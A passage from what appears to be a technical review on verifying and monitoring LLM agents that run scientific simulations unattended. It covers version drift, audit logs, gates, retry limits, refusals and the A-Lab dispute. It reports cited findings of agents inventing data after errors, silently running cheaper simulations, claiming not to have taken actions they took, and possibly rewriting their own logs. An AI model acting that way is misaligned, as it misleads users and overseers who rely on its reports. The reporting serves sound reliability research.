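The effect of changing models can also depend on the harness. *AgentSPEX* (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 in two agents that fix software bugs. One agent's score fell by 1.2 points, which may be noise, and the other's fell by 6.8. Developers therefore have to test the model, prompt and tools together. They also have to run all the stored cases, because there is no dependable way to tell which ones an update might break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign, such as the new model's low confidence in its answer, and found none that worked across tasks.

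*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically rerunning a fixed set of tests, covering important cases and past failures, whenever the model, prompt templates or document retrieval method changes. For simulations, a change of solver version should also trigger these tests, because the permitted syntax can change between releases, as it does in GEOS. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends accepting updates based on the validator's result, not on how closely the new text resembles the old. It also recommends pinning the model by requesting an exact version instead of the latest one.

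Pinning a model version may not be enough, because a provider can alter a hosted model without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the cause was a hidden change in the provider's infrastructure. Ordinary random variation could also explain a single failure. Running each stored case several times, on a regular schedule, would help distinguish a change in the hosted model from random variation.

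### What to record

A model may not repeat its decision, so the program has to save the decision. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) lists what an auditor may need to know about a decision, and most of the list applies to the rod.

| Record | For the rod |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The exact model, its temperature and its reasoning effort |
| Exact input | The words "open to the room" and the three permitted options |
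| Output | "Heat loss to the air" |
| Decision rule | The code that turns each option into a boundary condition |
| Resulting action | The line written into the input file |

The record should also give the versions of the prompt, solver and gates, any random seeds, and each gate's outcome. An auditor can then check the calculation by running the same code on the saved decision, which should reproduce 60 °C, apart from rounding, without calling a model. The auditor can also ask the model again to test whether it would still make that decision. A different answer does not make the first result wrong, but it identifies a decision the auditor should examine.

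A log has limits as evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's recorded reasoning may not be what drove its decision, and that the log does not record manual edits made outside the harness. A system could also rewrite its own log. One defense is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. But software that controls the whole chain can rebuild it. *Hearsay* (2026) therefore counts a log as independently checkable only if an outsider can compare it with something the system did not write, such as a copy of the fingerprints held elsewhere.

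### Invented data and unannounced shortcuts

The record has to cover an agent's actions as well as its answers, because the final report can look normal even when the agent has hidden a failure. If an agent asks a database for the rod's conductivity and gets an error message, it may make up a plausible number and carry on, which *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* calls "sophisticated fabrication". If the requested simulation is too slow, the agent may run a simpler one without telling anyone, which the paper calls "silent degradation".

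*Beyond Execution* (2026) examined 30 attempts by agents to reproduce published experiments and found silent degradation in 20% and incomplete runs in 53.3%. Agents that ran out of computing power either stopped or reduced settings such as the number of training steps without reporting the change.

The audit-grade harness has four parts. Scientific software runs in isolated packages with fixed versions. Cloud computing lets a simulation run at its intended resolution, which removes one reason to take a shortcut. A permanent log records every action. A verifier with a fresh context examines the work, and developers can set it to use a different model. The harness has been used in three case studies, including a simulation of heat in a data center, so there is no detection rate for either failure yet.

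With such a log, ordinary code could catch the simplest versions of both. It could reject any outside value that doesn't trace back to a successful retrieval, and check the method and resolution actually used against the specification. The program could still use a legitimate fallback, but it would have to declare it.

### Who looks after the program

Someone has to do this retesting for as long as people use the program. In a field report on eight projects that used coding agents on scientific software, Li and colleagues found that agents made new versions of a tool easy to produce, but it was still unclear who would maintain them. Several similar rewrites can spread users and experts across so many versions that nobody checks any one of them well enough to rely on it.

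The projects handled maintenance in different ways. The developers of MHCflurry, which predicts immune responses, released their changes within the original project. STAR, a widely used program for RNA data, no longer had an active maintainer, so its replacement went to a consortium that could share the work. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a summary of the report, warns that a rewrite without a clear owner and a credible maintenance plan may end up abandoned. OpenAI sells one of the agents involved and chose projects that were already under way, so the report may make the technology look better than it is, but this warning runs against the company's interest.

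An agentic program needs an owner even more than these tools do. Old code can often run for years on an old computer, but a provider can withdraw a hosted model. Someone then has to choose a replacement, rerun the stored cases and decide whether the program is still fit to use.

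## Measuring reliability for unattended use

When no person reviews individual results, the measure that matters most to a user is the share of delivered results that are wrong. In terms of the chance p that a run is correct, the gate's detection rate d and its false rejection rate f, the formula given earlier for this share becomes

(1 − p)(1 − d) / [(1 − p)(1 − d) + p(1 − f)].

Suppose 80% of runs are correct, and the gate rejects 90% of wrong results and 5% of correct ones. Then 2% of runs are wrong and pass, and 76% are correct and pass, so 2.6% of delivered results are wrong. Now suppose some requests are so hard that only 5% of runs are correct. With the same gate, 9.5% of these runs are wrong and pass, and 4.75% are correct and pass, so 67% of delivered results are wrong. The gate's error rates are the same in both cases, but far more of the results it checks are wrong in the second.

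### Retrying until a result passes

When the gate rejects a result, the program can run again. Retrying delivers more results, but a larger share of them are wrong. Suppose a program receives 10,000 requests, of which 10% are hard and the rest are routine. Assume that the rates above apply and that each retry is independent of the earlier attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Correct results | Wrong results | No result | Wrong share of delivered results |
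|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,888 | 275 | 2,837 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 8,799 | 475 | 726 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9,031 | 754 | 215 | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | 9,103 | 897 | 0 | 9.0% |

Most routine requests pass early, so 87% of the requests still without a result after three attempts are hard ones. Any result that later passes for a hard request is probably wrong. Going from three attempts to ten adds 232 correct results and 279 wrong ones.

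*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in short programming problems. It used each problem's ordinary tests as the gate and a much larger set to decide whether a program was correct. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the gate lost a fixed number of points, and returning no program scored zero. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models examined, even if computation was free. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero.

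Applying the same scoring to the table gives about 5,800 points for one attempt, 6,900 for three and 5,500 for unlimited attempts. If a wrong result did more than 25 times as much harm as a correct result did good, even a single attempt would do more harm than good on average. The retry limit should therefore depend on how much an error would harm the user as well as on the price of computation.

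The models in that study are old, but the limit it describes does not depend on the model. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for it. Let a = p(1 − f) be the chance that one attempt is correct and passes, and s = a + (1 − p)(1 − d) the chance that it passes at all. Within N independent attempts at one request, the chance of delivering a correct result is

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

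As N grows, this approaches a/s, which is one-third for the hard requests above. Only a better gate or a better model can raise that limit.

An average success rate doesn't show how much worse a model does on hard requests. Iyengar reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries per problem would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of the problems. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

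Adding more reviewers can fail for a similar reason. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Using the majority of nine judgments instead of a single one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and barely changed the share of delivered answers that were correct. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, using nine judgments helped by up to 4.8 percentage points.

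A gate can also catch a smaller share of wrong programs when the model is stronger. Iyengar found that a fixed set of programming tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o, so the detection rate fell from 98.5% to 69%. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. The two findings are compatible because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. For example, if the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then at these detection rates about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, against 3% of the strong one's. Developers who change models still need to measure the gate's detection rate again.

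Retries are seldom independent in practice, because the program often shows the model why the gate rejected its last attempt. The model may use that message to correct the error, or it may change the result just enough to pass. The GEOS system of Taverniers and colleagues allows at most two retries after a finished simulation fails its checks.

### Refusing to answer

A program that stops retrying has to refuse the request by reporting that it has no result. Refusing more often can make the results it does deliver more reliable. Suppose the developers in the example above tighten the gate until it rejects 98% of wrong results but also 30% of correct ones. With one attempt per request, the wrong share of delivered results falls from 3.8% to 1.1%. The program's coverage, the share of requests it answers, also falls, from 72% to 51%.

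Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the user weighs a refusal against a wrong result. In a test on software repairs, Iyengar found that filtering a single attempt through an LLM reviewer lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the reviewer rejected correct repairs. Under that score, a refusal and a wrong repair count as equally bad. When a simulation runs unattended, someone may lose an afternoon to a refusal, but a wrong result may end up in a design.

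Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count declining to answer as reliable behavior when a system finds its reasoning incomplete. A reliability figure based on that standard should appear with coverage, the share of requests the system answers, just as a detection rate should appear with a false rejection rate. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes reporting three rates together: the share of hazardous cases the system blocks, the share of safe cases it completes without unnecessary friction, and the share of blocks that name the specific condition that was not met. In the metal rod example, a user could fix the problem after reading "the request gives no rate of heat loss" but not after reading "unable to complete the simulation."

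Models don't refuse reliably enough for a program to leave that decision to them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents stop when they should. When the reason to stop appeared only during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign. In another 115 runs, the agent took the action and then reported that it had not. The models tested included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Newer ones may do better, but code that blocks delivery doesn't depend on the model detecting the problem.

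The code still needs a rule for missing or unclear evidence, and systems differ in the rule they use. Yang (2026) describes another system in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*.

| System | Missing evidence or unresolved check | Warning or failed check |
|---|---|---|
| GEOS system | Withholds acceptance and does not attempt a repair | A warning withholds acceptance; a failure can start a repair |
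| Verifier for MOOSE files | Gives a separate verdict, "unresolved" | Reports a violation |
| DeMARS | Should decline to certify the result, but the article's main text gives no exact rule | Goes on record for the reviewer |
| Judge Agent | Asks for a redesign up to three times, then refuses and names the condition that failed | Sends the result to an expert or back to the solver |

In the first group of MooseBench runs, 122 of the 348 runnable files satisfied every check and 46 had only unresolved checks. A pipeline that treated "unresolved" as a pass would deliver 168 files instead of 122, with no evidence that the additional 46 were right.

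The GEOS system also distinguishes a check that could not run from one that does not apply. A simulation without rock mechanics skips the mechanics checks and can still pass. This is sensible, but a check skipped by mistake could let a faulty simulation pass, so the rules for skipping checks are also part of the gate.

A workflow also needs a rule for requests that leave a choice open. The GEOS code applies a predefined default and logs it, or stops if it recognizes an ambiguity that no default covers. Taverniers and colleagues note that the log does not include values written by the language model. The model can therefore fill a gap with a guess that is not logged.

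### The Judge Agent study

Yang reports the most extensive test of a program that can refuse. A language model, called the Plan Agent, turns a request into a structured specification. A Judge Agent checks it, and an Execute Agent then writes and runs a solver. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero.

The Judge accepts only problems that meet four conditions:

1. **Specifiable.** A finite document can state the region, equations, boundary conditions, initial conditions, outputs and tolerance.
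2. **Stable.** The problem has exactly one solution, and a small change in the data changes it only slightly.
3. **Approximable.** Some numerical method has an error that shrinks toward zero at a known rate as the mesh gets finer.
4. **Certifiable.** A procedure can calculate an upper limit on the error and confirm that it is within the tolerance.

The usual rod meets all four conditions. If both its ends were insulated, it would fail the second, because any uniform temperature would be a steady solution. The fourth is stricter than the third, because a computer may be able to approximate an answer without being able to show that the approximation is good enough.

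Five gates run before the solver. They check that the units agree, that the boundary and initial conditions fit together, that the problem is well-posed (it has one stable solution and a numerical method that will converge to it), that the program has classified the problem correctly, and that the required accuracy is achievable with the available computing resources. Removing the well-posedness gate caused the most failures, 14 among the 72 tasks in the main trial. After the run, an audit tests whether the result obeys conservation laws, symmetry and physical limits.

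For the main trial, 12 scientists from 12 institutions each submitted six problems from their own research that they had already solved. A coordinator from outside the company collected all the problems before the program was run on any of them. Yang set the success criteria in advance but did not formally register them. The program succeeded on 64 of the 72 tasks (89%, with a 95% interval from 80% to 95%), compared with 53% without the Judge. On the 24 hardest tasks, it succeeded on 79% with the Judge and 29% without it.

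The eight tasks that did not succeed had very different outcomes.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct, no flag | 58 |
| Correct, but flagged by the audit | 6 |
| Refused because the problem was ill-posed | 3 |
| Refused because the request was ambiguous | 2 |
| Ran out of memory | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 1 |

Five of the eight were refusals, and Yang considers three of those correct. Two more were failures that a user would notice. At most one delivered a wrong answer, and that is uncertain because the results table lists the run as having failed the audit. So at most 1.5% of the 65 tasks that produced an answer were wrong, with an interval that extends to about 8%. Without the Judge, about 34 of the 72 answers were wrong.

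The audit flagged 6 of 64 correct answers, or 9%. Five of those flags disappeared only after someone consulted an expert. Yang's false alarm rate of 1.4% counts only the one that remained, so it understates how often false alarms would affect unattended use. A program with no expert on hand would have had to withhold all six answers or deliver them with a warning. It would have delivered 58 of the 72 without a flag, or 81%.

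A second result combines these tasks with 12 problems used to develop the Judge and 50 inputs designed to cause trouble. Without the Judge, 56 of the 134 cases were silent failures (42%). The gates before the run reduced these to 8 (6%), and the audit reduced them to 2 (1.5%). These percentages are of all cases, including refused ones, so the share of delivered results that were wrong is higher. Oddly, the failure rate without the Judge was lower on the 50 troublesome inputs than on the scientists' ordinary problems, at 34% (17 failures, found by subtracting those on the other two sets) compared with 47%.

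Both remaining failures occurred near a bifurcation, a point where a small change in conditions switches the system from one kind of behavior to another. For example, a column under a growing load stays straight until the load reaches a critical value, then buckles to one side. Near that load, tiny numerical errors can determine which way it buckles, and the calculated limit on the error becomes too large to be useful. Yang suggested changing a parameter by 5%, solving again and flagging the result if the answer changes by more than half, but had not yet tested this.

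A more common danger is that the language model writes the wrong specification, because the error limit applies only to the problem as specified. If the specification leaves out the rod's heat loss, the Judge could still certify an answer of 100 °C to within a hundredth of a degree, since the units agree, the problem has one stable solution and energy is conserved. The model wrote wrong equations for four of 20 deliberately ambiguous or incomplete requests. The Judge caught all four according to one passage in the paper, but 75% of them according to another, which would leave wrong specifications in about 5% of such requests. The rate for ordinary requests is unknown.

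The evidence is also uneven across fields. Medical CT image reconstruction has 200 cases, all testing the same kind of problem, while each of the other 11 fields in the main summary has 1 to 15. Yang reports 99% of expert quality on the CT images, based on an image score of 31.7 decibels compared with an expert score of 32.1. Decibels are logarithmic, so the 0.4 gap means the mean squared error is about 10% larger.

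Yang acknowledges a significant conflict of interest as the paper's only author and the sole founder of the company that develops the system. The outside coordinator and scientists reduce that concern for the 72 tasks. Three independent researchers also repeated the 12 development problems, but those problems had shaped the Judge's checks. The paper reports no outside replication of the main trial, so its large improvement is promising evidence from a single group.

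### How many test cases are enough

Even a flawless test leaves some doubt if it is small. The textbook formula for a 95% interval, the observed rate r plus or minus 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), gives no uncertainty at all when every case succeeds. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals fail on small tests of language models, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. With z = 1.96, its limits are

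[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For DeMARS's 93 successes in 100, this gives a range of 86% to 97%, so the true failure rate could plausibly be twice the observed 7% or half of it. For the GEOS system's 20 successes in 20, the lower limit is 84%. A program that failed 10% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one such test in eight.

Developers can support a claim that the failure rate is below q by observing enough successes in a row that the result would be unlikely if the rate were q. At that rate, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 0.05 when n is about 3/q.

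| Claim about delivered results | Checked results needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% are wrong | About 30 |
| Fewer than 1% are wrong | About 300 |
| Fewer than 0.1% are wrong | About 3,000 |

A single error among them raises the second figure from about 300 to about 475. These are counts of delivered results, so a program that answers 72% of requests needs about 420 requests to deliver 300. Someone also has to know the right answers to check the results against.

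Estimating a detection rate takes even more cases, because only the wrong results can be used. DeMARS produced seven failures in its 100 cases. Even if its gates had caught all seven, the interval for the detection rate would extend down to 65%. Showing a rate above 90% takes about 30 wrong results, all caught, and a program that is wrong 7% of the time needs about 430 cases to produce that many. Planting faults is quicker but tends to overstate the detection rate.

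The formulas assume independent cases. Ten runs of each of 30 problems don't count as 300 independent cases, because a misunderstanding that affects one run of a problem probably affects the other nine. Repeated runs instead test whether the program gives the right result every time, which Pass^3 measures for three attempts.

### Requests unlike the test set

Even a large test can misstate reliability if real requests differ from those in the test set. In the retry example, suppose that 30% of real requests are hard, compared with 10% in the test set. With the same program and gate, the share of delivered results that are wrong rises from 3.8% to 7.2% with one attempt per request, and from 9.0% to 21.8% with unlimited retries.

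Pan and colleagues require anyone claiming reliability to define what counts as a failure, state the operating conditions and supply evidence for those conditions. DeMARS was tested on crystals with two to five elements and no more than 40 listed positions. Code can reject a crystal with six elements, or at least mark the result as untested, but it can't as easily detect an unfamiliar kind of disorder in a crystal with three elements.

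*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes four properties of an agent: how consistent it is, how well it copes with changed conditions, how well it predicts its own failures, and how severe those failures are. It argues that making an agent more capable does not automatically improve these properties, so they need their own tests.

Developers can keep measuring reliability after release by checking a random sample of delivered results. Complaints alone are not enough, because users don't report failures they don't notice, and a count of complaints means little without the number of runs. Pan and colleagues give an example from tests of self-driving cars, where ranking companies by the total number of times their cars left autonomous mode gives a different order from ranking them by the number of times per mile.

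### Chains of programs

Lim and colleagues expect researchers to combine agentic programs with one another, as they combine simulation codes today. One program might turn a disordered crystal into a definite structure, and the next might calculate how well it conducts ions. If the structure is wrong but plausible, the second program can calculate correctly for the wrong material, and its own gates will not detect the error.

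If each of n steps is right with probability r, independently of the others, and every step has to be right, the chain is right with probability r^n. With ten steps that are each right 99% of the time, the chain is right about 90% of the time. For the chain to be right 99% of the time, each step must be right about 99.9% of the time.

Refusals also build up across a chain of programs. If five programs each answer 78% of requests and get 2.6% of their answers wrong, like the first example in this section, the chain would answer only 29% of requests, and about 12% of those answers would be wrong. The low answer rate puts pressure on developers to loosen the gates or allow more retries, both of which increase the number of wrong results.

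Errors in real workflows are correlated, and how this affects reliability depends on how the steps are connected. Suppose two steps each fail on 10% of requests. If both must succeed and they fail on the same requests, the pair succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 81% if their failures were independent. But when the second step checks the first, shared failures let more errors through, as happened when a model and its checker misread the same requests.

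*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two agents failed on the same task, using 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents used the same model, mistral-small-24b, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one of them failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between their failures, but choosing that model from another company did not significantly reduce it further.

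Voting among agents is less reliable when their failures share a cause. If three agents each fail 5% of the time independently, at least two of them fail in about 0.7% of cases. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) adds a cause that makes all three fail at once. If half of each agent's failures came from such a cause, the vote would fail at least 2.5% of the time, however many agents took part. The rule that combines the votes can also fail, and adding agents does not prevent that.

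Later steps in a workflow rarely correct early errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment by Barrak with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan in the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. Earlier mistakes can also cause new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that 20% to 48% of failures in three agent benchmarks resembled this pattern, although it notes that judging individual steps was subjective.

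An average success rate per step can also obscure which steps cause the errors. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long chains of reasoning were concentrated in a few hard steps. Nine perfect steps and one that works 90% of the time give almost the same overall success rate as ten steps that each work 99% of the time, but in the first case, adding one gate at the unreliable step could remove most of the errors.

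Testing the whole chain requires no assumptions about how its errors combine. About 300 end-to-end results, all correct, would support a claim that fewer than 1% are wrong. If the chain has ten programs, testing them separately would take about 3,000 correct results from each to support the same claim, and would still miss errors that arise only when one program's output becomes another's input.

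## The argument for removing the human from routine runs

Testing a program on hundreds of problems with known answers is expensive, so developers might prefer to have a person look at every result. Lim and colleagues object that human reasoning is costly, slow and hard to scale. Materials scientists handed their numerical work to computers long ago, and Lim and colleagues want to hand over the judgments within a narrow task as well. They call this complete delegation. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

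1. Developers can bound the task tightly enough to define a correct output.
2. The model's judgments have consequences that code can test.
3. Failures recur, so fixing each kind lowers the error rate.
4. Test results carry over to routine use.
5. People should therefore set the aims and improve the program, but they need not review each run.

The conclusion also requires that the remaining errors do too little harm to justify the reviews that would catch them. That depends on how the results will be used, so the same program may be ready for one purpose but not another.

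### Defining and testing a correct result

Bounding a task works best where experts already agree on what a good result looks like. Lim and colleagues' examples are choosing settings for a DFT calculation and building a model of a crystal defect. But code may not be able to apply the experts' standard. DeMARS has a narrow task, yet people had to inspect its 100 test structures to decide which were chemically reasonable. Lim and colleagues could reply that gates only need to check conditions that every correct structure meets, and that the program can refuse when there is too little evidence. Wrong structures that meet every condition would still pass.

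The RbCrO3F case supports the second premise well, because the calculated energies favored the analyst's rule of one fluorine atom per tetrahedron. Lim and colleagues concede that gates cannot always catch a hallucination or a missing chemical consideration.

Sometimes the available data cannot settle the question. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a lead compound in which tin and antimony might occupy separate positions or share them. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so they are almost as hard to tell apart with X-rays as oxide and fluoride ions. A program could calculate the X-ray data expected from each arrangement and report the result as undecided if the difference is too small to measure, but only if the model proposes both arrangements.

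### Fixing failures and relying on tests

Failures in DeMARS recurred, and people had to intervene less as the fixes accumulated. Lim and colleagues add that the underlying physics and chemistry change slowly, so a rule learned once should stay valid. But rules can be learned only from failures common enough to be seen.

Suppose 10% of a program's results are wrong. A few common causes account for half of these errors, and 500 rare causes, each affecting one result in 10,000, account for the rest. Fixing the common causes halves the error rate to 5%. If people then inspect another 1,000 results, they will find about 50 errors, nearly all with different causes, and fixing all of those causes lowers the rate only to about 4.5%. Rapid early progress is therefore a poor guide to the final error rate. Developers can limit the program to familiar kinds of input, but code may not detect that an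 input is unusual.

As for the fourth premise, scientists already trust ordinary software based on earlier tests, without recalculating each DFT energy by hand. A language model's decisions are less stable, so Lim and colleagues ask for careful versioning and continued auditing. Under their scheme, people would still examine some results, but users would not have to wait for a review of each one.

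### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known test of automated judgment in materials science predates agentic programs. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders and measured how the products scattered X-rays. Machine-learning models identified the compounds from the pattern of peaks. Code then checked each identification by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal so that its calculated pattern best fits the measured one. The lab used the outcome to choose its next experiment.

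The A-Lab's targets came from databases of DFT calculations, so every predicted crystal was ordered. Leeman and colleagues reexamined 36 results classed as full successes and found errors in 35. In 24, the prediction placed certain elements in separate positions, although the data showed no evidence of this and a disordered version was already known. In 18, the crystal model fitted the data very poorly. They concluded that the A-Lab had made nothing new. Five of its compounds were related to Naples yellow, a pigment with variants used in ancient Egypt.

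One target, Mg3NiO4, shows how code could have caught the mistake. If magnesium and nickel occupied separate positions, the pattern would have an extra peak near 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern had none. The size of the crystal's repeating cube also fitted an ordinary mixture of the two oxides. The cube's edge is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. In the sample it was 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the magnesium oxide value to the nickel oxide value, as expected if a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel. The team had fitted the data with a disordered version of the target instead of rejecting the prediction. Leeman and colleagues criticize this kind of testing because it looks only for confirmation, when it should also check whether known materials explain the data.

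Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that was in the training data and refitted the patterns for the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, for a corrected score of 36 of 57. These 36 are not the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. That removes much of the disagreement about disorder, but the two groups still disagree about how well some of the data support the identifications.

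Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, still describe the success rate as disputed. They tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the ingredients together, and counted a success only if an unreported compound formed in its predicted ordered structure. Three clearly met that standard, while ten targets formed disordered versions. Three other compounds had already been reported. The team had used the databases to exclude known compounds and found the earlier papers only in a later search, so people can mistake known compounds for new ones too.

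A simple check with a model by Jakob and colleagues might have helped choose the targets. The model estimates how likely a crystal is to be disordered, using only its formula. It gave a probability above 50% for nine of the ten targets that formed disordered versions, and for none of the six that formed a predicted stable structure. This comparison favors the model because the team had used it to select some of the ordered targets.

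The A-Lab's mistake has also led to a reusable test. Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, use crystal symmetry to search for known disordered versions of a predicted structure. For A-Lab targets, their program found 16 of the 19 disordered versions that Leeman and colleagues had identified, plus three new ones. The three it missed involved a kind of disorder that it does not cover. A match should prompt a search for evidence of ordering rather than an automatic rejection, because Di Gianluca and colleagues made a largely ordered compound, YAl3Cu2, whose known relative is partly disordered.

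Fixing one program does not fix the others. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) reports that Microsoft's MatterGen presented a known disordered compound as new. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, chemists had first made it in 1971.

The dispute is evidence against delegating a task before its developers have defined success and written tests that could reveal failure, but it is weaker evidence against delegation in general. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, told critics that a person could refine the data better but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Susan Latturner, a chemist outside both groups, told Chemistry World (2024) that a knowledgeable human was still needed until AI systems learned to handle shared positions. The knowledge is the important part, because *Nature*'s reviewers had already seen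 the original paper and it took specialists in this kind of disorder to find the problem.

### Approving the assumptions

In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) suggest dividing the work differently. A language model proposes the assumptions and the argument, Lean checks that the conclusion follows, and a person approves or rejects the assumptions. They think this last step can't be delegated, because scientific fields rely on unwritten conventions. In a gym, for instance, 40 plus 40 can equal 100 because the bar adds 20.

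The system was tested on four simple tasks: predicting the color of the next ball drawn from a box, estimating the number of fish in a lake, deciding when to salt water so that it boils soonest, and predicting how coffee cools. Two agents, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each attempted all four and eventually reached a correct answer with an accepted proof. The person read 16 to 97 lines per task, typically about 30, while the full proofs were typically about 300 lines long.

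The person reviewed work 27 times across the eight runs, which implies that they sent 19 versions back for changes. All 19 had already passed Lean, so the human review was more than a formality. However, the experiment did not test whether reviewers overlook bad assumptions.

Lean doesn't check whether a proof's assumptions match the actual problem, as a simplified version of the ball problem shows. Suppose a box of 50 balls holds 40 black ones, and someone draws ten black balls. If the drawn balls stay out of the box, the chance that the next ball is black is 30/40, or 75%. If each ball goes back before the next draw, the chance is 40/50, or 80%. Lean would accept a proof of either answer because each follows from its assumptions, so someone has to know how the balls were drawn to tell which answer is right.

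Proofs expose some hidden assumptions, since a deduction fails if it lacks a step, but a proof can still succeed when a physical effect has been left out. An agent that forgets evaporation can still prove how long the coffee would take to cool without it. A person reading the list would have to notice the omission, which the newcomer simulating graphene could not do.

Simulations add a further difficulty. Lean could easily prove that the rod's right end is at 60 °C, given the conductivity and heat loss, but in a large finite element calculation the numbers come from a solver outside Lean. The proof would have to assume that the solver's output is accurate or include a proven limit on its error. For simulation, the useful part of the proposal is the review of assumptions, which amounts to having a person confirm the specification.

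Assumptions that stay the same across runs need approval only once, when an expert writes the template. Medvedev and colleagues suggest something similar, a database of assumptions that experts have certified. They disagree with Lim and colleagues mainly about assumptions that differ from run to run, such as the fluorine rule for RbCrO3F. Lim and colleagues would test that rule with a calculation, while Medvedev and colleagues would have a person approve it. Neither group has measured which method catches more errors.

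### Do agents use the evidence they collect?

Another objection is that agents do not reason scientifically even when they get the right answer. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight fields, on tasks ranging from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown chemicals. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of a sample of written traces and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The 68% counts any task in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

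The researchers also built a statistical model of what predicted success. The language model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation the statistical model explained, and the scaffold, or harness, accounted for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds cannot repair the reasoning. But they compared only two scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the agent wrote its tool calls. Tools counted as part of the task, and neither scaffold added task-specific gates of the kind DeMARS uses. The 1.5% is therefore weak evidence about whether such gates help.

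Agents ignored evidence most often in bounded tasks, at a rate of 82%, compared with 60% in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. Yet the best agents scored nearly perfectly on some well-specified simulation tasks. A routine confirmation that a file has loaded may need no response, and an agent following a sound procedure can succeed without discussing it. Ignoring evidence becomes dangerous when it contradicts the procedure. In DeMARS, for example, the analyst has to notice when the calculated energies conflict with its own specification. If developers can state what counts as a conflict, code should check for it.

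Like any log of an agent's reasoning, the traces may not show what drove its decisions. A researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) makes the same point. An agent could use a result it never mentions, or mention one that had no effect on its decision.

The models in the study were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, so the percentages do not describe current systems. The stronger models proposed more hypotheses and gathered more evidence, but their reasoning had a similar structure. Three old models are too few to show that this pattern will last. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, found a related problem in a particle physics simulation. Agents reached results that looked right, but their reasoning was incorrect and failed when conditions changed. This happened in 4 of 20 attempts with the paper's main model and 4 of 8 with two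 other frontier models. These samples are small too, but they show why tests should vary the conditions as well as check the answer.

### Would a stronger model need fewer gates?

The opposite view is that models will soon be good enough to make specialized gates unnecessary. *Rongzai agent* (2026) offers some support. It describes an agent that performs Rietveld refinement, the step that caused so much trouble at the A-Lab, on neutron diffraction data. The agent's fits are competitive with or better than those of human experts, while fixed workflows for the same job tend to fail when the data are unexpected.

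The agent's score is R_wp, which measures the mismatch between the observed pattern y and the calculated pattern y′:

R_wp = √[Σ w(y − y′)² / Σ wy²],

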